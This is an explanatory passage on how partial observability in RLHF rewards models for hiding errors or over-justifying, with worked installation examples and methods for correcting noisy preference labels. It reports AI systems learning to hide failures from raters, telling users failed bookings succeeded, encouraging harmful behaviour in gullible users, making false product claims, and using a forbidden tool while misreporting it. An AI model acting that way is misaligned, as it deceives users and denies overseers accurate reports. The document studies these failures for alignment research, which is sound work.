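The rater who values the silent log at −2 overestimates the hidden failure by 3 points, because its true return is −5. The same rater underestimates the run that stopped after the drivers, which has a true return of 1, by 3 points. Averaging each kind of error over all the runs a policy produces gives the policy's average overestimation and underestimation errors.

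Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two failures, both relative to the policy with the highest true return. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the rater. The definition requires only that training favours a policy that gives raters false beliefs, not that there is any intention to deceive.

A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than another policy but also a lower true return. The rater gets a more accurate picture of what the policy did, but the policy does worse overall. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly one-hour meeting explaining the past week's work to an advisor. The advisor learns more about that work than from a 15-minute explanation, but the shorter explanation would have left the rest of the hour for planning.

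Their main theorem covers cases in which the policy that looks best to the rater is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best. In such cases, the policy that ordinary RLHF selects must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof starts from the fact that, for any policy,

J_obs − J = average E⁺ − average E⁻

The selected policy looks better than the truly best policy but has a lower true return, so the gap between its apparent and true return is larger. That gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the selected policy must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the truly best policy.

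Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* as a minimum size for the rater's error. If the selected policy is truly 3.5 points worse than the best one, the rater's errors must favour it by at least 3.5 points.

The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log and that raters judge a log by its expected value under their beliefs. It also assumes unlimited labels, a reward model that can give any score to a whole run, and training that finds the highest-scoring policy.

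### When failures leave no trace

In the CUDA example, the outcome depends on the rater's suspicion, which is the probability they assign to a hidden failure when they see no message about CUDA. The table shows the average return at r = 1 for three policies that all install the drivers first.

| Chance that CUDA installs | Policy | True return | Return as it appears at 50% suspicion | Return as it appears at 90% suspicion |
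|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Try CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Try CUDA and log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Try CUDA and hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When CUDA installs successfully half the time, the best policy is to try installing it and log any errors. But to a rater with 50% suspicion, hiding errors looks better. Half the runs succeed and earn 11 points, and the other half leave a silent log that the rater values at −2, so the average is 4.5. RLHF then selects the policy that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation with an average overestimation error of 1.5 points.

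An error in the log makes a run look 5 points worse to the rater than a run they know stopped after installing the drivers. A silent log makes it look worse by (5 + r) times the rater's suspicion, where suspicion is the probability they assign to a hidden error and r is the extra penalty for hiding one. Hiding the error therefore looks better than showing it when suspicion is below 5/(5 + r). With r at 1, this threshold is 83%, so RLHF selects the right policy at 90% suspicion. If users disliked hidden errors more and r were 5, a suspicion above 50% would be enough to prevent hiding.

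More suspicion does not help when CUDA installs only 10% of the time. The agent should then stop after installing the drivers, but the log would show nothing about CUDA. At 90% suspicion, RLHF selects the policy that tries CUDA and logs errors, which usually fails but shows the rater that the agent is not hiding anything. This is overjustification, and the policy loses an average of 3.5 points. At 50% suspicion, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, which meets both definitions.

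In this example, stopping is the best policy when the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, yet RLHF never selects it in that range, however suspicious the rater is. If the agent tries CUDA and hides errors, a failure looks the same to the rater as stopping and a success looks much better, so the attempt always seems worth making.

### When successes leave no trace

In the second example, the agent has installed Python and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. The default setting logs only errors, so a successful installation leaves no message. A verbose setting also reports success, but it fills the log with text the user does not want. Successfully installing NumPy earns 5 points, a failure loses 1 point, and a long success message loses r points.

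Here the outcome depends on trust, which is the probability a rater assigns to NumPy having installed successfully when they see no message about it. The table counts points from the moment Python is installed, with r = 1 and a 50% chance that NumPy installs.

| Policy | True return | Return as it appears at 90% trust | Return as it appears at 10% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after Python | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
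| Install NumPy with default logging | 2.0 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The best policy is to install NumPy with default logging. At 90% trust, RLHF selects stopping instead, because the rater gives the agent credit for an installation it never attempted. At 10% trust, RLHF selects verbose logging, which gives up an average of half a point to prove that the installation worked. With a chance of success p, the switch comes at a trust level of

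(p × (6 − r) − 1) / 5

which is 30% in this case. Default logging never looks best at any level of trust. Its successes look the same as stopping, but its failures show up in the log, so stopping always looks better.

Changing the raters' attitude can therefore replace one failure with another. If a developer told trusting raters to assume that silence meant that nothing had happened, the agent would no longer gain by doing nothing, but it would start producing unwanted messages.

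An agent can hide bad news it didn't cause. In another example from Lang and colleagues, an agent gives up points to hide a bad start to a run or, with different rewards, to show a good one.

Lang and colleagues show that sometimes no pattern of labels makes RLHF select the best policy, even if raters choose their labels strategically. In a concrete version of their abstract example, an agent can make either a thorough repair, which works 90% of the time and otherwise fails visibly, or a cosmetic one, which always looks like a successful thorough repair. If raters reward repairs that look successful, the agent scores highest with the cosmetic repair. If raters penalise such repairs, the agent scores highest by failing visibly.

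### How training makes a harmless error harmful

A rater's errors can cancel out in a fixed dataset and still cause harm once a developer trains a policy on the labels. Suppose half the silent logs in the original CUDA data come from runs that stopped after the drivers and half from hidden failures. Silent logs then have an average true return of −2, and a rater with 50% suspicion values them at −2. The rater overestimates half of them by 3 points and underestimates the other half by 3, so a check of the average would find no bias.

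After training on these labels, the agent always tries CUDA and hides any errors, so every silent log comes from a hidden failure. The rater still values each one at −2, which is always 3 points too high now that training has removed the runs the rater used to underestimate.

Lang and colleagues also prove that this problem would disappear if the rater knew which policy had produced each run and reasoned perfectly about it. A rater who knew that the agent always hid its errors would value every silent log at −5. With a 50% chance of success, hiding errors would then appear to return 3 points on average, and logging them would appear to return 3.5, so RLHF would select the right policy. The apparent and true average returns would match for every policy, although the rater might still misjudge individual runs.

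Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic. A rater who met them could work out a policy's average return without looking at any logs. The rater would also have to change their beliefs every time training changed the policy, but developers usually collect many of the labels before the final policy exists.

Experiments show that language models can learn to exploit even a small group of unreliable raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In conversations resembling therapy, some users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. Their background descriptions included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

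Even when only 2% of users wanted approval for harmful behaviour, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage it, while still giving other users appropriate advice. Few users would have liked such encouragement, so its average rating across all users would have given little warning. These users were not missing information, but the example shows that errors too rare to affect an average can still matter if a policy can detect where they occur.

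### How far the theory applies

Lang and colleagues tested their calculations on the two installation examples with a simulated rater. They gave the reward model the rater's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of runs, then computed the policy with the highest learned reward. In the CUDA example, the selected policy switched at the predicted levels of suspicion. In the NumPy example, the predictions were wrong in only four of the cases tested, and in those four RLHF chose verbose logging instead of stopping. These tests support the mathematics but do not show how people judge logs.

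Real raters probably do not assign a probability to every possible course of events. Lang and colleagues suggest that people instead form expectations about the features they care about, such as whether a program works. The researchers consider their model of how raters choose optimistic, and they expect real raters to cause problems at least as serious as those it predicts.

The theorem also does not show how often the two failures occur or how much harm they do. It applies only when the policy that looks best to raters is not actually the best. Raters can overrate a policy that is still the best one available, or underrate one that would not be the best anyway.

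The theory also assumes that what the rater sees depends only on events, so it leaves out agents that report on their own work. A chatbot can change the rater's beliefs just by making a false claim.

### Evidence from trained models

Williams and colleagues tested this kind of false claim with a booking assistant. The assistant tried to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the simulated user could not see. The simulated users tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned the error. After training on this feedback, the assistant often said that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it discouraged the user from travelling or continued the conversation as if it had not tried to book anything.

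In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, described earlier, people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. A simulated judge provided the training labels, but 200 real people then used the chatbots. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0. People who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.16, while those who used the chatbot trained on ratings that considered outcomes averaged 0.43. The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, so the difference in outcomes could not be seen from those ratings.

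In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined what chatbots trained on immediate ratings told customers about product features the customers could not see. The table shows how often one of the chatbots claimed that the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted.

| What the chatbot knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
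| No information about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also estimated the chatbot's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that training had mainly changed what it told customers and had less effect on its ability to identify true claims. This resembles deceptive inflation, since customers who believed the chatbot would overestimate the product.

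Li and colleagues found a similar effect in small AI agents that answered questions using a search tool. The agents could also use a forbidden tool that gave them the correct answers, and the reward depended only on their success at the task. Three models used the forbidden tool in fewer than 1% of cases before training and in 99.7% to 100% after ordinary reinforcement learning. They falsely presented the results as ordinary web searches in only 5% to 15% of cases.

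In the same study, rewarding appearances did not always increase deception. Agents in a role-playing test could hide a mistake or a bad motive from a user, and a reward model scored their answers. Training on these scores raised one model's deception rate from 88% to 93% but lowered another's from 69% to 31%. The estimates were imprecise, especially for the second model.

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, human raters accepted more wrong answers after RLHF, as deceptive inflation would predict. But when the critics writing in ICLR Blogposts gave the policy and the reward model the full stories, training made the answers more accurate. This fits the theorem, which predicts a failure only when the policy that looks best is not the best. With the full story available, answering correctly was probably also a good way to get a high score.

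The critics agree that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead people, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users. They doubt that the original experiments show how often it happens when developers train on labels from paid raters. None of these experiments measured overjustification, so the evidence for that failure comes mainly from the theorem and the small simulations.

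## Correcting preference labels after collection

Developers who know something about the errors in labels they have already collected can correct for those errors when they estimate win rates or train a model. This is easiest when errors occur at random and hardest when they depend on something raters could not see.

### Random flips

The simplest error is a flip, in which a label records the opposite of the rater's full-information preference. Suppose each label has the same probability ε of being a flip, and a share p of full-information labels would favour output A. The share of actual labels that favour A is then

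observed = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (observed − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

If ε is 20% and 62% of labels favour A, p is 0.42/0.6, or 70%.

Random flips do not change which output most labels favour as long as the flip rate ε is below 50%, but they shrink the Bradley–Terry gap by a larger fraction when the preference is strong. At a flip rate of 20%, a true share of 60% becomes 56%, and the gap keeps 59% of its size. A true share of 90% becomes 74%, and the gap keeps 48%.

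The correction also multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − 2ε)², because it divides by 1 − 2ε. The table shows how many labels with flips give the same precision as 100 labels without them, for a pair whose labels split nearly evenly.

| Flip rate | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 10% | 156 |
| 20% | 278 |
| 30% | 625 |
| 40% | 2,500 |

At 50%, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

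The developer also needs a separate estimate of ε, because different flip rates can produce the same observed share. An observed share of 62% could come from a true share of 62% with no flips, 70% with 20% flips, or 80% with 30% flips. *PORT* (2026) cites estimates that 20–40% of labels in common preference datasets are wrong, but any such estimate depends on what counts as wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes choose an answer without having any underlying preference, in which case there is no true preference for a correction to recover.

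### Correcting flips during training

Most pairs have only one label, so developers cannot correct the observed share of labels favouring each output in a pair. They can instead change the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the penalty for each label is −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gives to the reported choice.

Two early methods adjust this penalty for a known flip rate. Label smoothing, which Mitchell applied to DPO in 2023, gives the reported choice a weight of 1 − ε and the opposite choice a weight of ε. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, showed that this does not undo the effect of flips, and proposed a different loss:

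robust loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the reported choice − ε × loss for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the full-information label is A, the model gives A a probability of 80%, and ε is 20%. The table shows the penalties for a correct label and a flipped one, and their average when one label in five is flipped.

| Method | Correct label | Flipped label | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
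| Label smoothing | 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Robust loss | −0.24 | 2.07 | 0.22 |

Averaged over label flips, the robust loss equals the ordinary DPO loss on the correct label. Label smoothing instead makes the model more cautious. If 90% of full-information labels favour A and flips reduce the observed share to 74%, a model trained with label smoothing will settle at about 64%.

The robust loss varies more from label to label, so it needs more data. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the trained policy's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to 1/((1 − 2ε)√n), where ε is the flip rate and n is the number of labels. At a 40% flip rate, 1/(1 − 2ε) is 5, which takes 25 times as many labels to offset. This matches the table of label numbers.

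More recent methods try to identify which labels are wrong. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) starts with ordinary DPO and then compares each label with the partly trained model's prediction. Training mostly reinforces the label if the two agree, partly reverses it if they strongly disagree, and treats the pair more like a tie if the model has no clear prediction. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) instead gives each label a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means full trust, 0.5 means that training ignores the label, and 0 means that training reverses it.

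Luo and colleagues compared these methods by flipping random labels in a set of 19,852 comparisons and training a small language model on the altered data. Another AI model then compared each trained model's answers with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels. A score of 50% means the two were equally good.

| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
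| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust loss | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability weights | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The robust loss recovered part of the performance lost to flipped labels, although the researchers had given it the true flip rate. They also gave label smoothing the true rate, but it did worse than no correction. Cho and colleagues tested both methods without adding flips, and neither was consistently better than ordinary DPO.

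The two newer methods did well at every flip rate, but perhaps not mainly because they identified the flipped labels. They also beat ordinary DPO when no flips were added, with scores of 53.8% and 52.8%. According to Luo and colleagues, PLC-DPO spread its corrections so evenly that they fell on flipped labels no more often than chance. The reliability weights were better targeted, but they flagged only about 30% of flips, and at least half of the labels they flagged were correct. Both methods may help partly by making training less sensitive to any single label.

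Any method is limited in how well it can recognise a flip from one label. Suppose a developer knows that 75% of raters would prefer A with full information, and the one available label favours B. The label could be flipped, or it could come from one of the 25% who really prefer B. Luo and colleagues show that if flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, even the best possible method will misclassify 25% of labels on such a pair. The figure falls to 5% when 95% of raters would prefer A with full information.

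These methods also assume that what the model learns first is mostly right. If most raters miss the refund error and prefer tidy code, the model will learn that preference first. The labels from the few raters who found the error will then look flipped, and training will reduce their weight or reverse them.

### Flips that depend on the pair

Real labeling errors are unlikely to occur at the same rate for every pair. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. To account for uneven error rates, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate the probability that each pair's label was flipped, using features such as answer length.

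They tested this by flipping up to 40% of labels according to such features, then measuring how often the trained models identified the better answer in pairs with unaltered labels. For a small model at 40% flips, accuracy was 51.9% with ordinary DPO, 53.9% with label smoothing, 47.7% with the robust loss and 70.8% with the new method. The models' own answers differed much less in quality, beating the untrained starting model's answers 64% of the time with ordinary DPO and 70% with the new method.

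The test favoured the new method because the researchers generated the flips with the same kind of formula that the method fits. The formula is also unsuited to some common biases. It uses the average length of the two answers and how much their lengths differ, but not which is longer, so it can represent raters who make more mistakes on long answers but not raters who favour the longer answer.

This kind of bias changes the preferences a model learns. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, preferences depended on several features of the outputs, and some of the label flips depended on a feature that should not have mattered. The angle between the learned mix of features and the true one averaged about 34 degrees with ordinary DPO. The robust loss left it unchanged, and the reliability weights reduced it only to 32 degrees. When all labels were correct, the angle was 9 degrees.

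### Different error rates for good and bad outputs

Raters may recognise correct outputs more often than wrong ones, in which case the correction needs two rates used in medical diagnostic testing. Sensitivity, q1, is the share of correct outputs that raters accept (the hit rate, not the d′ of signal detection theory). Specificity, q0, is the share of wrong outputs that they reject, so the false positive rate is 1 − q0.

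If θ is the true share of correct outputs, raters accept

observed = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Suppose raters accept 90% of correct programs and reject 60% of wrong ones, and they accept 70% of a model's programs overall. The true share of correct programs is then (0.7 + 0.6 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.6 − 1), or 60%. Out of 100 programs, raters accept 54 of the 60 correct ones and 16 of the 40 wrong ones, for a total of 70 accepted.

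With these error rates, the acceptance rate is too high when fewer than 80% of programs are correct and too low when more than 80% are. It also halves the differences between models. If a better model raises the share of correct programs from 60% to 80%, acceptance rises only from 70% to 80%. When the two error rates are equal, the formula is the same as for random flips.

The same calculation works for preference labels if "correct" means that a model's output would win with full information and "accept" means that it won under the usual limits. It estimates the overall win rate but does not show which labels are wrong. In the example, 16 of the 70 accepted programs are faulty, but the formula cannot identify which ones.

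### Calibration sets

To estimate the two rates, a developer needs a calibration set, a sample of items judged both under the usual limits and with full information. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes how to estimate the rates when an AI model judges the outputs and human labels serve as the standard. The same method can be used when human raters with limited information judge the outputs and full-information labels serve as the standard.

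The estimated rates are uncertain, and this uncertainty carries over to the corrected figure. With n ordinary labels, and a calibration set of m1 correct items and m0 wrong ones, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

[observed × (1 − observed)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

Suppose a developer estimates the rates in the last example from 100 correct and 100 wrong programs. Even with unlimited ordinary labels, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. With 1,000 programs of each kind, it narrows to between 57% and 63%.

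Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human votes as the standard. They estimated the win rates of six models, using 10% of the human votes for calibration and the rest to check the results. The correction brought the average error close to zero for all six models. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were wide, averaging 18 to 27 percentage points.

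If full-information labels are available, using them alone can be better than using them to calibrate a judge. Lee and colleagues derive a formula for when calibration gives the more precise estimate. If the true win rate is 50% and the judge is equally accurate on wins and losses, the judge must be right at least 85% of the time. None of the seven AI judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was that accurate, although one was on an easier benchmark.

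Correcting with q1 and q0 works for any share of correct programs, as long as raters accept correct and wrong programs at the same rates as before. Subtracting the average error in the calibration set can fail when that share changes. Suppose half the calibration programs are correct. With the rates above, raters accept 65% of them, an overestimate of 15 points. If 80% of a new model's programs are correct, raters accept 80%. Subtracting 15 points gives 65%, while the formula gives the correct 80%.

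Training can break this condition by making wrong outputs harder to recognise. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the false positive rate rose from about 30% to 48% after RLHF. Suppose that, both before and after training, 35% of programs are correct and raters accept 70% of the correct ones. The table shows what happens if the developer keeps using the rates from before training.

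| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that are correct | 35% | 35% |
| Programs that raters accept | 44% | 56% |
| Share corrected with the old rates | 35% | 64% |

The outdated correction shows a 29-point improvement where there was none, a larger error than the 12-point rise in the uncorrected figures. A developer therefore has to measure the rates again on the new policy's outputs. Rates can also differ between short and long programs, or between topics, and each group then needs enough calibration items of its own.

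### Asking several raters

Asking more people to judge each pair reduces random error but amplifies errors the raters share. The majority of five independent raters is right 84% of the time if each is right 70% of the time, but only 32% of the time if a hidden flaw lowers each rater's accuracy to 40%.

Suppose 20% of the pairs in a dataset have a hidden flaw of this kind. Replacing each single label with the majority of five raises overall accuracy from 64% to 73%, but lowers accuracy on the pairs with hidden flaws.

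Other methods give more weight to reliable raters. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each rater's error rates without knowing the right answers. It starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It then calculates how often each rater disagrees with those labels, uses the results to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. This works better than a majority vote when raters make different kinds of mistakes.

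A related model, GLAD, also allows for the difficulty of each item:

P(correct label) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × ease))

A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an ease of 1, and 55% of the time when the ease is 0.1. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies a version of the Dawid–Skene approach to preference labels and removes the pairs that it estimates to be ties.

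All these models estimate the correct labels from patterns of agreement, so they can treat an error as correct when raters share it. Suppose five raters judge 100 pairs, and only one of them notices the flaws in 30 of the pairs. All five judge the other 70 correctly. The Dawid–Skene model will estimate that the four who missed the flaws are always right and that the careful rater is right only 70% of the time. Such shared errors are plausible. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that people who work under the same conditions can err in the same direction, and that reward models are then likely to learn the error.

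### Rater models from image and video research

Researchers who study image and video quality have a similar problem, because some viewers give higher scores than others and some are inconsistent. *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements* (2016) models each score as the sum of the video's true quality, the viewer's bias, the viewer's random error and an extra error for videos that are hard to judge. *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (2020) leaves out the last part:

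score = true quality + viewer's bias + viewer's inconsistency × random error

A computer estimates all the unknowns together by finding the values that make the scores most probable. Viewers with erratic scores then count for less, so researchers don't have to decide whom to exclude. If one viewer's random errors are typically twice as large as another's, the first viewer's scores get a quarter of the weight. *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Rendered Human Avatar Videos* (2024) applies this kind of model to videos of human avatars in virtual reality.

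The model cannot separate a bias that all viewers share from the quality of the videos. If everyone scores every video one point too high, the scores are the same as if every video were one point better. To get a single solution, researchers require the viewers' biases to average zero, which adds any shared bias to the videos' estimated quality. The model also assumes that each viewer's bias is the same for every video. Blur raised attractiveness ratings by 0.46 points on average in Orghian and Hidalgo's face experiments, and the model would count that increase as a real difference in attractiveness.

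For preference labels, estimates of rater inconsistency are more useful than estimates of leniency, because paired comparison already cancels general leniency. Inconsistency estimates can help identify raters whose labels deserve less weight.

### Grades, ties and "cannot judge"

Developers can also ask raters how much better one output is, rather than only which is better. Many do, and have used the answers in improvised ways. For example, the Llama 2 paper required a larger score gap for "significantly better" than for "slightly better", with both sizes chosen by hand.

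*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates these sizes from the labels. Its model divides the possible score differences into intervals, one for each answer, with ties in the middle. Suppose the boundaries are at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and A scores 1 higher than B. Raters would then answer as follows.

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| A much better | 27% |
| A slightly better | 35% |
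| Tie | 20% |
| B slightly better | 14% |
| B much better | 5% |

On new data, the model's predictions were within one level of the actual answer about 85% of the time. But the grades reflect only the size of the difference raters perceived. Someone who never tested the refunds may sincerely call the tidy program "much better". A rater's confidence has the same limitation. Low confidence can help a developer find unstable labels, but raters who don't know they missed something have no reason to report low confidence.

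With a tie option, raters don't have to invent a preference. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates variation caused by raters' mistakes from variation caused by making them pick one answer when they consider several acceptable. To correct for the forced choice, a researcher needs to know how often people who picked one answer would also have accepted another. The forced choices do not contain this information, so the researcher must let some raters select every answer they find acceptable.

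A separate "cannot judge" option could help distinguish outputs that are equally good from outputs whose differences are hard to see. The labelling form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) has the options "Tie" and "Both bad / cannot judge". The second groups raters who are certain that both answers are wrong with raters who cannot tell. Even a separate option would work only when raters realise they lack information.

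### Pairs of equal quality

A developer can measure a bias directly by using pairs of outputs known to be equally good. In Xing's formula, where the log odds are η + βΔ, only the default tendency η remains when the true difference Δ is zero. A developer could show raters the same answer in two formats. If 60% chose the version with headings, η would be 0.4 in favour of headings for that pair. The developer could measure the effect of missing information in the same way, by showing raters the same output in full and with part of it hidden.

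In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on pairs of exact duplicates, where any answer except a tie is a false preference. Dark current is the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. In the main experiment, two judges each saw 102 duplicate pairs under a neutral instruction and again under a strict one, and neither judge ever expressed a false preference.

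The judges varied much more in how often they chose the better of two different answers. Under the neutral instruction, they chose the answer that the benchmark marked as better in 82% and 87% of pairs, compared with 59% and 79% under the strict instruction. A judge can therefore pass the test with duplicates and still miss many real differences.

Exact duplicates can also be too easy a test. In a smaller experiment, Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie for all 40 duplicates of ordinary text. But when two answers met the same requirements in different words, it always chose one of them, and in 58 of 60 pairs it chose the same position even after the researchers swapped the answers. Pairs that differ only in irrelevant features are therefore more informative than exact copies, provided someone has checked that the two answers are equally good.

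Removing false preferences can make a judge miss real differences. For another judge in this experiment, a strict instruction reduced false preferences from 26% to zero but reduced success on the smallest real differences from 94% to 50%, because the judge declared more ties. This resembles a stricter criterion in signal detection theory, though the researchers had too little data to rule out a loss of sensitivity. None of these experiments tested human raters.

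### Response times

People tend to choose faster when two options differ more, so response times might show how strong a preference is. In the tilted-bar experiment that Xing re-analysed, people took an average of 2.2 seconds to choose when the bars were equally close to the target angle and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

Xing measured how many bits of information the labels and response times contained, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. A label contained 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time contained 0.035 bits about the size, far more than the label, but a developer would still need many response times to learn much about a pair.

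Individual raters also differ in speed. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) therefore compare times only within groups of similar judgments, such as those by the same rater. Their method trains a reward model to give larger score gaps to choices a rater made faster. With simulated choices and times, it needed 61% to 83% as much data as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to reach the same accuracy. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) also reports better results on image preferences when training uses response times as well as choices.

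These results may not carry over to text. When Kaufmann and colleagues tested their method on language data, they used agreement between raters instead of response times. The time a person takes to compare two answers depends on how long the answers are and how much of them the person reads. A quick choice may mean that one answer is obviously better, or that the rater stopped reading before reaching an error. Xing's participants had to judge a single visible feature, so they could not skip the evidence.

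Response times may also not show that a task has become harder. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, raters spent almost as long on each program the model wrote before RLHF as on each one it wrote afterward.

### What a correction has to know

The right correction depends on how the errors arose, so the same labels can support opposite conclusions. Suppose raters compare many pairs of programs, one tidy and one not, and choose the tidy one 70% of the time. If random errors flipped 20% of the labels, the tidy program is actually better in about 83% of pairs.

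Suppose raters choose the tidy program in 70% of pairs. If they choose it 90% of the time when it is better and 60% of the time when it is worse, it is better in only 33% of pairs. More labels of the same kind would not show whether those rates are right, so the developer needs other evidence about how the errors arise, such as a calibration set.

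## Modelling the rater's beliefs and paying for fuller review

A calibration set shows how often raters make mistakes. If a developer also knows what raters think happened in each case, they can look for the values that would lead people with those beliefs to choose those labels. Alternatively, the developer can spend more on each label by showing raters more of the output or helping them check it.

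### Fitting rewards to what raters believe

Ordinary RLHF treats a label as a judgment of what the agent did. Lang and colleagues also worked out what a developer can learn by treating the label as a judgment of what the rater believes the agent did. This requires a model of the rater's beliefs.

In their NumPy example, a log that does not mention NumPy could come from a run that stopped after installing Python, worth 1 point, or from one that went on to install NumPy silently, worth 6. A rater who thinks the successful run is 90% likely values the log at 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5 points, and ordinary RLHF gives both runs that score.

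A developer who knows about the 90% can work out a separate value for each of the two runs, because other runs leave logs with only one explanation. If the agent tries to install NumPy without Python, it fails visibly and scores −1. If it installs Python and then fails with NumPy, it scores 0. Installing Python therefore adds 1 point. Doing nothing scores 0, so stopping after Python must be worth 1 point. A silent success is then worth (5.5 − 0.1 × 1) / 0.9, or 6 points. As in ordinary RLHF, the labels determine these values only up to a constant.

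This method does not work in the CUDA example, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was ready to hide errors. Both runs are worth 11 points, but if the rater thinks they are equally likely, the labels show only that their average is 11. Values of 1 for a success with normal logging and 21 for a success with error hiding would fit any possible labels equally well.

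The wrong values can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, a logged failure is worth −4 and a hidden one −5. If a success is wrongly valued at 21 when errors are hidden and 1 when they are logged, hiding errors appears to return 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × (−5) = 8 points on average, and logging them appears to return 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1.5. The true averages are 3.0 for hiding and 3.5 for logging, so logging is better.

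### The ambiguity in symbols

Let G be the list of true returns for all possible runs. The belief model acts as a matrix B that turns these returns into observation returns, the values the rater expects from each log. A second matrix, Γ, adds up the rewards for the individual steps of each run to give its return. The result depends on two sets:

- ker B, the kernel of B, contains every change to the returns that leaves the expected value of every log the same.
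- im Γ, the image of Γ, contains every list of returns that some set of step rewards could produce.

Lang and colleagues prove that a list of returns G̃ fits unlimited labels perfectly if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ is in ker B ∩ im Γ

Here c is a constant, and they call the overlap ker B ∩ im Γ the ambiguity. In the CUDA example, G′ could subtract 10 points from a success with normal logging and add 10 to a success with hidden errors. The two changes cancel in the rater's expectation, so G′ is in ker B. A developer could produce G′ by changing the rewards for those two outcomes, so it is also in im Γ.

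In the NumPy example, two changes could cancel within the silent log in the same way. But any step rewards that produced these changes would also change the value of a run with an unambiguous log. The overlap therefore contains only zero, and the labels determine the true return up to a constant.

### A test with a simulated rater

Lang and colleagues tested the method in four cases where ordinary RLHF selects the wrong policy. They gave it the simulated rater's exact beliefs.

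| Case | Ordinary RLHF | With the belief model | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Log errors | Stop after the drivers | Stop after the drivers |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 90% trust | Stop after Python | Default logging | Default logging |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 10% trust | Verbose logging | Default logging | Default logging |

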